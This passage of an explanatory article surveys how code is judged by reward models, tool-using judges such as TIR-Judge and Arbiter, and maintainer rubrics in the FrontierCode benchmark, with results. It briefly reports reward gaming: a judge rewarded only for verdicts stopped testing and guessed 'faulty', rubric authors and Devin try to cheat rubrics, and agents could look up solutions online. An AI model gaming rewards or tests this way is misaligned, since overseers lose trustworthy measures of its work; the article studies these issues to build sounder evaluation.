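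The overall figures for correctness combine types of code on which accuracy differed widely. Nemotron was right about 99% of the pairs in which people had inserted bugs into HumanEval solutions, but only 76% of the pairs taken from bug-fix commits. The largest Themis model scored almost 100% on the first type and 93% on the second. A set of 37 pairs is closer to the problem posed by Program B, because the wrong program in each pair passed most of its tests. Nemotron chose the correct program in 21 of these pairs, and the largest Themis model did so in 33.

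The readability result may overstate how well the largest Themis model judges maintainable code. The model was right 90% of the time on commits found with the same search method as its training data, but only 59% of the time on the 128 maintainability fixes checked with CodeQL. The smallest Themis model scored 66% on those fixes, and most existing models were also near chance. The large model may have learned what accepted readability commits typically look like, which could be useful but is not a general ability to judge maintainability.

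Further experiments support training on each criterion. When Paul and colleagues trained the 8B model only on correctness pairs, it scored 90% on correctness but 59% on speed and 62% on readability. Naming the criterion in the prompt mattered less. A version trained without the criterion named in its prompt scored 88% overall, two points below the full model, and lost four points on readability. Training on several languages helped more. With 50,000 training pairs each, a model trained on all eight languages scored 85% and one trained only on Python scored 79%. The largest full model had similar accuracy in every language, from 90% in C++ to 95% in Java.

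Choosing between two programs is easier than finding a good one in a long list. Paul and colleagues therefore had the models rank 40 solutions to each contest problem in C++, Java and Python. The largest Themis model's top ten included a correct solution at least 97% of the time. Athene's top ten included one less than 30% of the time, even though Athene had the best overall accuracy on pairs among the existing models. CodeScaler-8B did about as well as the Themis model of the same size, so the broader training brought no clear advantage on contest problems.

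The last experiment used pairs of programs altered to mislead a judge. Depending on the language, the largest Themis model was 81% to 83% accurate and the 8B version 72% to 75%. The 0.6B version scored between 50% and 53%, which is close to guessing. Misleading comments would not affect the result of running the code.

A reward model can replace tests in training. *CodeScaler* compares the two on three sets of programming problems. Models trained with the reward model scored 0.6 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over four benchmarks, than those trained with test results. Contest problems usually come with tests, so execution should be at its strongest in this comparison.

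### Reading whole patches

Most research on model judges concerns single programs. He and colleagues found 27 studies that judge generated code and only five that judge patches. A patch is harder to judge by reading because its effect depends on the rest of the project. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads the final patch and the complete log of the agent that wrote it, including the files the agent opened and the output of its commands. The log may contain results from tests the agent ran, so the reward model can benefit from execution without running anything itself.

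The model answers only YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

Shum and colleagues trained their reward model on about 100,000 logs, which they labeled by running the fail-to-pass tests. Using the model requires no environment, but training it required many, and any mistakes in the tests carried over into its training. They removed tasks that no agent had solved, because those tasks often had unfair tests or incomplete descriptions.

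The reward model SWE-RM was evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks left after OpenAI's developers filtered the original benchmark. An agent made 32 attempts at each task, and SWE-RM picked one. With Qwen3-Coder-Flash as the agent's model, this raised the share of resolved tasks from 51.6% for a single attempt to 62.0%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best method based on generated tests reached 54.6% with Flash and 67.6% with Max.

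Earlier reward models that read patches had done slightly worse than those generated tests, so reading alone doesn't explain the improvement. SWE-RM had far more training data than the earlier models whose figures are public, which were trained on about 3,000 logs each. It could also read much longer logs. Only 12.5% of the logs fit within 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), while all of them fit within 256,000. The share of resolved tasks rose from 67.4% with the shorter limit to 74.4% with the longer one.

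A reward model can be good at picking the best attempt and still be unsuitable for training, because selection depends only on which attempt ranks first, while training uses the scores of all of them. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that improved patch selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When they used each to train an agent, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The model that made training collapse was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones across the whole range, and its scores were poorly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 are successful.

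Shum and colleagues then trained agents with three kinds of reward. The agent trained on test results alone reached a success rate of 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The one trained on SWE-RM's scores alone improved faster at first but had weaker results later. The agent trained on both did best, at 54.8%. Its reward was 1 + s for a patch that passed the tests, s for one that failed and s − 0.5 for an unfinished attempt, where s is SWE-RM's score. A passing patch never earned less than a failing one, but the score could still distinguish between two patches with the same test result. On four other benchmarks, the agent trained on both again did best, and the other two scored within about one point of each other.

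Raghavendra and colleagues make the judge's reasons more explicit. An agent explores the project and writes a rubric for each issue, and a model then scores each patch against it. With candidates from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the selected patches resolved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. With both models they tried, the rubrics beat the strongest alternative by at least 3.5 points. The exploration was essential, because rubrics written without it were less specific to the project and more ambiguous.

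Reading can also supply training examples from projects for which nobody has built a separate environment. *Dockerless* (2026) describes a judge that searches a project for evidence about a patch and then has a language model give the verdict. Its developers collected 16,000 attempts by coding agents and used the judge's ranking to choose 4,000 for training. They still had to run tests to measure the judge's accuracy, using the results to label 776 patches as correct or incorrect. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) also searches for evidence but uses fixed rules to decide when the evidence justifies a verdict.

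## The case for a judge that runs code itself

A tool-using judge is a judge model that can run code as well as read it. It writes a program, runs it in a sandbox, reads the output and gives its verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey from January, lists one such judge, CodeVisionary, that can run programs and unit tests, apply a linter, take screenshots and browse the web. In a later survey with the same title, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), code execution and search were the most common tools among 34 judges of various kinds.

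The argument for a judge that runs code itself is that reading and running make up for each other's weaknesses. People usually write a test suite before they see the program, so its inputs may miss that program's weak points. A model that only reads the code can spot a weak point but has to guess what the program does there. A judge with execution tools can look for weak points and then run the program to check them. A language model still makes the final decision, so the judge can also consider qualities that no test covers, such as readability.

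Deng and colleagues describe how their judge, Arbiter, found a flaw in a contest program that had passed every official test. Arbiter first compared the program with a slow, simple solution on 2,000 random inputs and found no wrong answers. It then identified a loop whose running time grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries. It built an input with 200,000 identical entries, which requires 40 billion steps, and the program exceeded the time limit. Random inputs would almost never contain such a large group. Reading the code alone would have left some doubt about whether it was too slow, because compilers can sometimes replace a loop like this with a formula.

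### An ordinary judge with tools added

Findeis and colleagues built what they call an evaluation agent around an ordinary pairwise judge. It works in four steps:

1. **Domain assessment.** A model looks at each answer and says whether certain tools would help, for example whether the text "might benefit from running code."
2. **Tool run.** For each answer, the agent sends the task and the code to OpenAI's code interpreter, a service in which a model writes and runs Python. The instructions describe the code as a student's work and ask the model to think of unit tests.
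3. **Final decision.** A model receives the task, both answers and the tool's conclusion about each. It writes a short justification and picks the better answer.
4. **Fallback.** If no tool seems useful for either answer, the agent skips the tool run and the final decision and returns the ordinary judge's verdict. If tools seem useful for only one answer, it chooses between the two routes at random.

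The agent also has a tool that checks facts on the web and another for mathematics, and it can use each tool once per answer. The interpreter may run many tests, but it passes only its last conclusion to the model that makes the final decision. If it tries Program B only on [1, 2, 4] and concludes that the code works, the model receives that conclusion with no record of how little was tested.

Findeis and colleagues tested the agent on 310 difficult problems from APPS, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each problem, they paired a known correct solution with the first GPT-4 solution that failed. A simple judge based on GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the correct solution 31% of the time, and adding the agent raised this to 71%. With ArenaHard, a judge prompted to write its own answer before comparing, the figure rose from 38% to 72%. The agent used the fallback for 0.2% of these pairs.

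These gains of 40 and 34 points probably overstate what running the code contributed. The judges without tools scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Findeis and colleagues suggest that these judges preferred the style of model-written code, since models are known to favor text that resembles their own. People had written the correct solutions and GPT-4 had written all the wrong ones, so a judge with this preference would tend to choose the wrong answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from overriding the preference, which would matter much less if the same author had written both solutions. Measured against guessing, the agent's advantage is 21 or 22 points. Even that figure is uncertain, because the model making the final decision still sees both programs and may have kept some of the preference.

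On easy problems, the tool lowered agreement with the labels by up to 9 points across the judges. Judges based on GPT-4-class models already chose the correct solution more than 97% of the time on pairs from HumanEval, so the agent could gain three points at most. Findeis and colleagues think the code-running pipeline may have added noise; a single bad test can overturn a correct verdict.

The fixed steps also mattered. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code interpreter and web search without those steps, it did no better than GPT-4o without tools on any of four datasets, including APPS. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often ignored the required answer format and gave no usable verdict.

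Findeis and colleagues also inspected 30 of the agent's mistakes, all from general chat and safety questions. In nine cases the agent had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, it checked the facts in two replies to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the refusal. The ordinary judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30 cases, including six of the nine with an unsuitable tool. Because none of the mistakes involved judging code, they don't explain the losses on HumanEval, but they do support the paper's advice to restrict any added tool to tasks where it is very likely to help.

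### Training a judge to use the tool

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed steps with training. Their judge, TIR-Judge, decides for itself when to run code. It writes some reasoning r₁ and a program c₁, and a Python interpreter runs the program and returns the output o₁. The judge then continues from everything written so far. After k rounds, the record is

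s(k) = r₁, c₁, o₁, r₂, c₂, o₂, …, r(k), c(k), o(k),

and the judge either starts another round or gives its verdict. With Program B, r₁ might say that the set lookup could match an element with itself, c₁ would call the function on [3] with target 6, and o₁ would be True. That is enough to reject B. If c₁ crashes, the judge sees only the last line of the error message, which keeps the record short.

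Xu and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward for an attempt is

R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 · 1[Rt = 1 and Rf = 1]).

Each part is either 0 or 1:

- **Rc** is 1 if the judge prefers the right answer. When it scores answers one at a time, the right answer must get the higher score.
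- **Rt** is 1 if the judge's programs run without errors and it makes no more than three tool calls.
- **Rf** is 1 if the output follows the required format. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, the judge must also have used no tools.
- **1[…]** is 1 if both conditions in the brackets hold, and 0 otherwise.

A wrong verdict earns nothing, however well the judge used its tools. A right verdict earns 1 if the judge also meets the other requirements and 0.1 if it doesn't. A judge that picks the correct program after three successful runs earns 1, but a fourth run would cut this to 0.1. A judge that runs code to compare two pieces of personal advice also gets 0.1, even if it picks the better one. Over many examples, the judge learns to use the tool where running code is likely to be useful and to avoid it elsewhere. The rule is crude because it depends on the type of prompt, not on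 whether a particular run changed the verdict.

The training set had about 26,000 examples, a quarter of them about code. Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. TIR-Judge-Distill first learned from about 10,000 successful examples produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero had no teacher and alternated between reinforcement learning and further training on its own successful attempts, preferring short ones that used few tool calls. Xu and colleagues estimate that training the 8B models cost about $340 for Distill and $690 for Zero.

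Xu and colleagues emphasize averages over several kinds of task, but results vary widely between them. On a benchmark called PPE Correctness, the 8B Zero model averaged 75.7%, against 65.5% for the original Qwen3-8B without tools. The biggest gain, from 58.4% to 80.8%, was on instruction following, where the judge has to check requirements such as using the letter O at least 40 times. In one example, Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 Os in two answers by reading them, while a short program written by TIR-Judge counted 58 and 60. The table shows the results on code separately, as the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer.

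| Judge | PPE average (five tasks) | PPE's basic Python problems | CodeJudgeBench | Code in RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reading only | 65.5 | 57.8 | 60.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with the tool, no training | 65.7 | 54.3 | 54.9 | 60.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill 8B | 73.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading only | 74.8 | 86.5 | 66.5 | 80.0 |
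| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the tool | 78.0 | 85.2 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| RRM-7B, reading only | 65.4 | 61.2 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| RRM-32B, reading only | 75.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

Without special training, the tool didn't help Qwen3-8B or Gemini on any of the three code benchmarks. Gemini lost more than ten points on one of them, although its PPE average rose. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's losses to a limit on the number of turns, since the model sometimes kept calling the tool and reached the limit before it finished.

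After training, the 8B Zero model scored 7 to 11 points higher on code than Qwen3-8B did when it only read the code. Some of that gain comes from the training itself. Xu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same examples without the tool, and it did worse than the judge with the tool on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly better on chat and safety. However, the 4B Zero model scored slightly lower on RM-Bench's code than the untrained 4B model, 66.4% compared with 67.3%.

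RRM is a family of judges trained to reason in text alone. The 7B version scored below both 8B TIR-Judges on all three code benchmarks, while the 32B version scored above them. RRM-32B is four times their size and was trained on about 16 times as many examples, so running code seems to make up for only some of a small judge's weakness. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in only one random order, so position bias could account for some of the smaller differences.

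Choosing among several programs gave clearer results. BigCodeBench has 1,139 coding problems that require using a variety of libraries. With one answer per problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 285. When a judge chose among several answers to each problem, the number solved rose to 379 with RRM-7B and 448 with TIR-Judge-Zero 8B. TIR-Judge's lead over RRM-7B was smaller with answers from two other models, at 26 and 39 problems.

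The argument for tool-using judges applies only partly to TIR-Judge. It checks claims by running code, but it isn't asked to weigh readability against correctness. It is prompted to ignore writing style unless style affects whether the answer follows the instructions.

### Showing the judge what the program did

A simpler approach is to run the code first and give the results to the judge. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues tested this in *BigCodeArena* (2025) on programs with visible results, such as websites, games and diagrams. On their platform, a user makes a request and two unnamed models each write a program. The platform runs both programs, and the user can click through them, edit the code and vote for the better one. Zhuo and colleagues turned 4,731 of these votes into a benchmark called BigCodeReward. The judge must predict whether the user preferred the first program, the second or neither,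 so random guessing is right about a third of the time.

Each of the 15 judges attempted the benchmark twice, once with only the code and once with the results of running it, which could include text output and screenshots. Thirteen scored higher with the results. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, the highest score. The gains were greatest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%. A picture of a diagram clearly shows whether its labels overlap, which is hard to tell from the source code.

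InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, and a smaller model from the same family fell from 55.9% to 48.0%. Both improved on problem-solving tasks, where programs more often print text. The screenshots may therefore have misled them, since a judge can benefit only from evidence it can interpret.

The overall improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges became better at recognizing correct code. The voters based their votes partly on seeing the programs run, so giving a judge information from those runs should bring its predictions closer to their votes, whether or not the votes were right. The judges also saw only the initial screenshots, so they couldn't tell if a button did nothing when clicked.

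Running the code didn't always give users a clear favorite. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalyzed the votes and found a near tie in 27 of 66 model pairings. Its explanation is that users also care about readability, maintainability, efficiency and design, which running a program doesn't fully show. That would support having a judge model weigh these qualities after the code has run. But some of the paired models may have been about equally good.

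### Asking for a counterexample

Users' votes can't show whether a judge's claim about a bug is true. Deng and colleagues address this by requiring their judge, Arbiter, to support its rejections. Arbiter receives a contest problem and one program. It can run Python and shell commands but has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict and a diagnosis, and if it rejects a program that compiles, it must supply a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. A separate system then checks that the input is legal and that the program fails on it.

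Most of the reward depends on this check. The judge gets 0.05 for correctly calling a program faulty, another 0.05 for a script that runs, 0.10 for a legal input, 0.75 for an input that breaks the program, and 0.05 for the right type of failure. It gets the full 1 for correctly accepting a program, since no single input can prove a program correct.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verdict, and the judge largely stopped testing. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could get a high reward by guessing "faulty" without running anything. Its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. When TIR-Judge compares pairs, it can't get a high reward by always choosing the same position, because neither position is usually right.

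The table compares GPT-5.5 with a single base model judging code by reading it, with tools, and after training as Arbiter. The accuracy figures are for programs written for USACO contests in 2026. The counterexample figures also include a second set of faulty programs from another contest site.

| Judge | Accuracy on easier problems | Accuracy on harder problems | Faulty programs broken by a counterexample | Estimated output cost per program |
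|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 66.4% | 64.6% | 16.1% | $0.001 |
| Qwen3.6-35B with tools | 85.6% | 65.3% | 40.6% | $0.006 |
| Arbiter | 94.2% | 84.5% | 62.7% | $0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 94.4% | 90.8% | 81.5% | $0.291 |

Before training, tools added 19 points on the easier problems but less than one on the harder ones. Tools also changed the kind of mistake the model made. On the harder problems, it accepted only 25% of the correct programs by reading alone and 61% with tools. But its rejection rate for faulty programs from the other site that had passed the standard tests fell from 88% to 67%, perhaps because it took a failed search for a bug as evidence that there was none. Training raised acceptance of the correct programs to 67% and rejection of the faulty ones to 83%.

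GPT-5.5 did better than Arbiter on the harder problems without running any code, so access to a tool is no substitute for a stronger model. But it cost about 65 times as much per program. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.5 with tools, so it doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain from them.

Arbiter was also useful for choosing and repairing programs. Deng and colleagues had it choose from 64 solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, all written by one model. A random choice was correct 66.2% of the time and Arbiter's choice 82.6%, while a perfect judge would have reached 86.3%. In an earlier experiment with the same setup, choosing with CodeRM's generated tests reached 71.4%, but the candidates were not identical and Arbiter may have used more computing time.

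To test repair, Deng and colleagues gave two models Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis and let them submit up to eight revisions. The diagnosis explains what is wrong with the code, which a failed test doesn't do. Both models scored higher with this feedback than with the official judge's verdict and score, at every level of difficulty. Adding the counterexample script to the diagnosis did not consistently help.

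### Costs and failures

Running code takes longer than reading it. Qwen3.6-35B wrote roughly 10,000 tokens per program when it only read the code and 48,000 to 70,000 when it used tools. The cost estimates in the table cover only the text the models wrote, not the text they read or the machines that ran the code. A tool-using judge also needs an environment in which the code can run, as a test suite does. The experiments above mostly avoid this difficulty by using self-contained programs.

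A judge's own checks can be wrong. In the example with 200,000 identical entries, Arbiter had to fix an error in its slow comparison program before it could continue. If it had trusted the first version, it might have attributed its own mistake to the contest program. A judge that misreads the task may also write a comparison program with the same error as the code it is checking. This is the same circularity that affects generated tests, and it is harder to notice than an error like Arbiter's.

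Some mistakes happen because the judge doesn't use its tools properly. Three experienced programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses and found 65 incorrect and three too vague to help. In 37 of the incorrect ones, Arbiter reported a bug in a program with full official marks, without a working counterexample. In 21, it described the run-time behavior of a program that didn't compile, which it could have discovered with one command.

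Errors when the judge runs its own code are a smaller problem, at least for TIR-Judge. Syntax errors affected 1.2% of the code written by the 8B Zero model and 5.0% of the code written by the untrained model with the same tool.

A judge can also get good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using judges, describes a task in which an agent had to find a paper and rename its file. The judge searched for the new file and reported that it didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens, or the software may have recorded an earlier answer. In another case, an agent had to fix a neural network layer that expected 256 input channels when it should have expected 512. The judge read all of the right file but didn't know enough about the network to recognize the bug.

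Whether tools help also depends on the model using them. *AgentHorizon* (2026) compares judges that assess how agents carried out long tasks on a computer, which is a different problem from judging code. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could inspect the record of a task with tools, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. A judge is therefore worth testing both with and without tools, on the kind of task it will judge.

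A separate check on the judge's evidence can catch some of these failures. In the audit of Arbiter's diagnoses, among programs that compiled, the counterexample broke the program in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was right and in 10.3% where it was wrong or vague. A system could therefore reject a program only after the judge's input has made it fail. It would need a way to confirm that the input is legal and the expected output is correct, and it would let through faulty programs for which the judge found no working counterexample.

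## The case for testing what can be tested and letting a model grade the rest

A judge that chooses its own checks can choose badly. Arbiter described how some programs behaved at run time without finding out whether they compiled, and the agent built by Findeis and colleagues sometimes picked an unsuitable tool. A fixed division of labor takes that choice away from the judge. Someone who knows the project writes a rubric in advance, assigns whatever can be checked mechanically to a test or another program, and leaves the rest to a language model.

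This arrangement uses each method where it is most reliable. Tests are used to check whether the code works, but they can't rank two patches that both pass, and maintainers turn down patches that work. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. A language model can grade the qualities that the tests leave out, and its grading mistakes can't make a patch pass if it failed a required test.

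Specific questions are also easier for the model to grade. To judge whether a patch is good, it must first decide what "good" means, but it can check whether every database call uses the project's existing helper function just by reading the code. When the model gets a specific question wrong, the rubric's author can rewrite that criterion and leave the others alone. A rubric also applies the same criteria to every patch, whereas a judge that writes its own tests may write a better one for one patch than for another.

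FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is a benchmark built this way. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the rubrics, spending over 40 hours on each task. A coding agent receives the project's guidelines on testing and style and a short description of the task, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark that uses real software projects.

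### Six criteria and their methods

The rubrics cover six criteria: whether the patch solves the problem, whether it breaks anything else, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether the agent's own tests are meaningful, whether the patch stays within its task, and whether the code is well written. A single method covers both regressions and style checks, while two methods cover correctness.

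| What is checked | Method | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Add the benchmark's test files to the project and run them | All the tests pass |
| Correct behavior on open-ended tasks | Have a model adapt the tests or the application code to fit the patch, then run the tests | All the adapted tests pass |
| Regressions, build and style | Run a shell command | The command reports success |
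| The agent's own tests | Run them on the code as it was before the fix | The tests fail |
| Scope | Check which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help | The changes stay within the limits |
| Code quality | Have a model read the changes with a written prompt | The model's score reaches a threshold |

To pass the check, a test written by the agent must fail on the broken code, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. Suppose an agent repairs Program B and adds a test that expects False for [3] with target 6. The old program returns True, so the test fails on it and passes the check. A test that expects True for [1, 2, 4] with target 6 would pass on the old program, so it wouldn't show whether the repair worked.

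Lu and colleagues treat a test's failure on the old code as a sign that the agent understood the problem, but a test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. If it calls a function that the patch introduces, it will fail on the old code whatever it checks, because the function doesn't exist yet. Requiring this failure therefore filters out tests that pass despite the bug, but lets some useless tests through.

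The limits on scope can specify which files the agent may change, must not change or must delete. They can also cap the number of changed lines, the growth of the code or the number of files involved. A simple program can check all of these. FrontierCode uses a language model to check finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function.

Adapting the tests addresses a problem that also affected SWE-bench, where some tests required details missing from the issue. Suppose a task asks for a function that finds pairs but doesn't specify its name. The tests call `has_pair`, but the agent has named its function `contains_pair`. Without changes, every test would crash and a correct patch would fail. FrontierCode's mutagent tool uses a language model to change the name in the tests to `contains_pair`, so they can run and check what the function returns.

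This means a model now helps judge correctness, so the division of labor is less strict than it sounds. If mutagent changed an expected output along with the name, a wrong patch could pass. Mutagent may also edit the application code, and then the tests run on code slightly different from what the agent wrote. Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent makes such mistakes.

### Blockers and the score

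The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. If a patch fails a blocker, the maintainer wouldn't merge it (add it to the project). Blockers usually concern correctness, but they can also concern speed, scope or the way the code is written. Non-blockers, such as preferences about readability, affect the score but wouldn't prevent a merge.

Each criterion has a weight w. Let p be 1 if the patch meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With n criteria,

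score = 0, if the patch fails any blocker;

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ), otherwise.

The following example uses invented criteria and weights. The task is to repair Program B. Patch 1 keeps the set but adds each number only after looking for its partner, and also reformats an unrelated file. Patch 2 replaces B with Program A and adds a test that B already passed. Patch 3 returns False for any list with fewer than two elements but otherwise leaves B unchanged, so it still matches the 4 with itself in [1, 2, 4] when the target is 8.

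| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Blocker | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's tests pass | 4 | yes | met | met | failed |
| The build, linter and existing tests pass | 2 | yes | met | met | met |
| The agent's new test fails on the old code | 2 | no | met | failed | met |
| No unrelated file changes | 1 | no | failed | met | met |
| The model grader finds the code clear and concise | 1 | no | met | failed | met |
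| **Score** | | | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0** |

Patch 3 doesn't fix the bug, but without the rule about blockers it would score 0.6, only slightly less than Patch 2's 0.7. The rule prevents good style from making up for broken code. It also makes scores depend heavily on which criteria the maintainer labels as blockers. If the last criterion were a blocker, Patch 2's score would fall to 0, while doubling that criterion's weight would only lower it to 0.64.

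Published results suggest that blockers determine most of the score in practice. In a post on X in June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of tasks, with a pass rate of 57.6%, where passing means clearing every blocker. Since failed attempts score zero, the successful ones must have averaged 53.8 / 57.6, or about 93%. The model therefore lost about four points overall to non-blockers and 42 to failed blockers. Style still matters to the result, because some blockers are about style.

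### Two patches with the same output

One such blocker appears in a task from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some of the warnings run over several lines. These two versions, with invented messages, show the difference that matters:

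```cpp
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`. An ordinary test of the output therefore gives the same result for both. But if a developer later redirects warnings to a file, the second version will send the first line of this message to the file and the rest to the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version, and because the criterion is a blocker, its patches scored zero.

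The example supports looking beyond tests, since the fault is real and a careful reviewer would want it fixed. It's less clear that the patch deserves a zero. The task requires the new function for every warning, and the later lines are part of the warning. In an ordinary review, though, a maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would correct the lines in a few minutes. FrontierCode doesn't allow revisions. A patch that scores zero may still have value, because the score means only that the maintainer wouldn't merge it as submitted.

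### How the authors harden a rubric

A test either accepts a patch or rejects it, so an author who knows the patch is wrong can see immediately whether the test needs work. A rubric is harder to check because two correct patches can deserve different scores, and the author has to find out whether the better one scores higher. Lu and colleagues describe several steps for doing this.

The author first justifies every criterion in writing, then plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. If an attempt succeeds, the rubric has a gap. For the pair-finding task, Patch 3 would be a good attempt, since it passes a suite whose only new test uses the list [3].

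Next, the author looks for false rejections by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. If this solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If the rubric gives all four nearly the same score, it can't separate good patches from mediocre ones.

An experienced contributor reviews each task, and then a researcher at Cognition reviews it. Most tasks go back for revision several times. The researchers also solve a random selection of tasks themselves to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

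These steps are more thorough than checking that the reference solution passes, and other benchmarks could copy them. Their main limitation is that the same person writes the rubric and most of the solutions used to check it. If the four solutions come out in the intended order, the rubric reproduces its author's ranking, but another maintainer of the same project might rank them differently.

### Results from June to November 2026

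FrontierCode originally had three sets of tasks. Extended contained all 150, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50. Each model attempted every task five times at each reasoning-effort setting, and Lu and colleagues reported each model's average score at its best setting.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. The best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus needed. On Main and Extended, Opus scored 34.3% and 51.8%, compared with 16% and 37% for Kimi.

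The low scores on Diamond depend heavily on which tasks it contains. If all tasks count equally and the same setting was best throughout, Opus averaged about 55% on the 50 tasks in Main but not in Diamond and about 87% on the 50 easiest. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used the models' own results, the low score on the hardest 50 is partly a result of how those tasks were chosen.

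The lead didn't last long. Claude Fable 5, which wasn't in the launch results, scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The article compares this with 13.4% for Opus 4.8, so 29.3% must be the Diamond score.

Version 1.1 kept the Main and Extended sets. According to Epoch AI, it still lets agents look things up on the internet, but an attempt now scores zero if a check finds that the agent consulted a source containing the solution.

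In October, Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a larger revision. The tasks come from 55% more projects and now include security fixes and performance improvements. They have 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The table shows scores on both versions, with each model at its best setting.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
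|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them more clearly. Their order also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. Some models apparently handle larger tasks and stricter blockers much better than others.

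In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The much older Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended in June, but the newer model isn't worse at coding. The tasks, the blockers and the rule about the internet have changed since then. Every model in the table lost points between versions of the benchmark, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. Scores are comparable only within one version and one set of tasks. Even then, the software that runs the model can differ, since Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the systems used.

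### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Many of the new blockers concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. These criteria cover requirements that the task doesn't state but that an agent could infer from the description and the code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a closely related part, a thorough agent fixes both.

Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task to write a faster version of part of a software library. The task description lists the cases that the hidden tests cover and requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the old. Users rarely write such detailed instructions, so FrontierCode is probably closer to everyday work.

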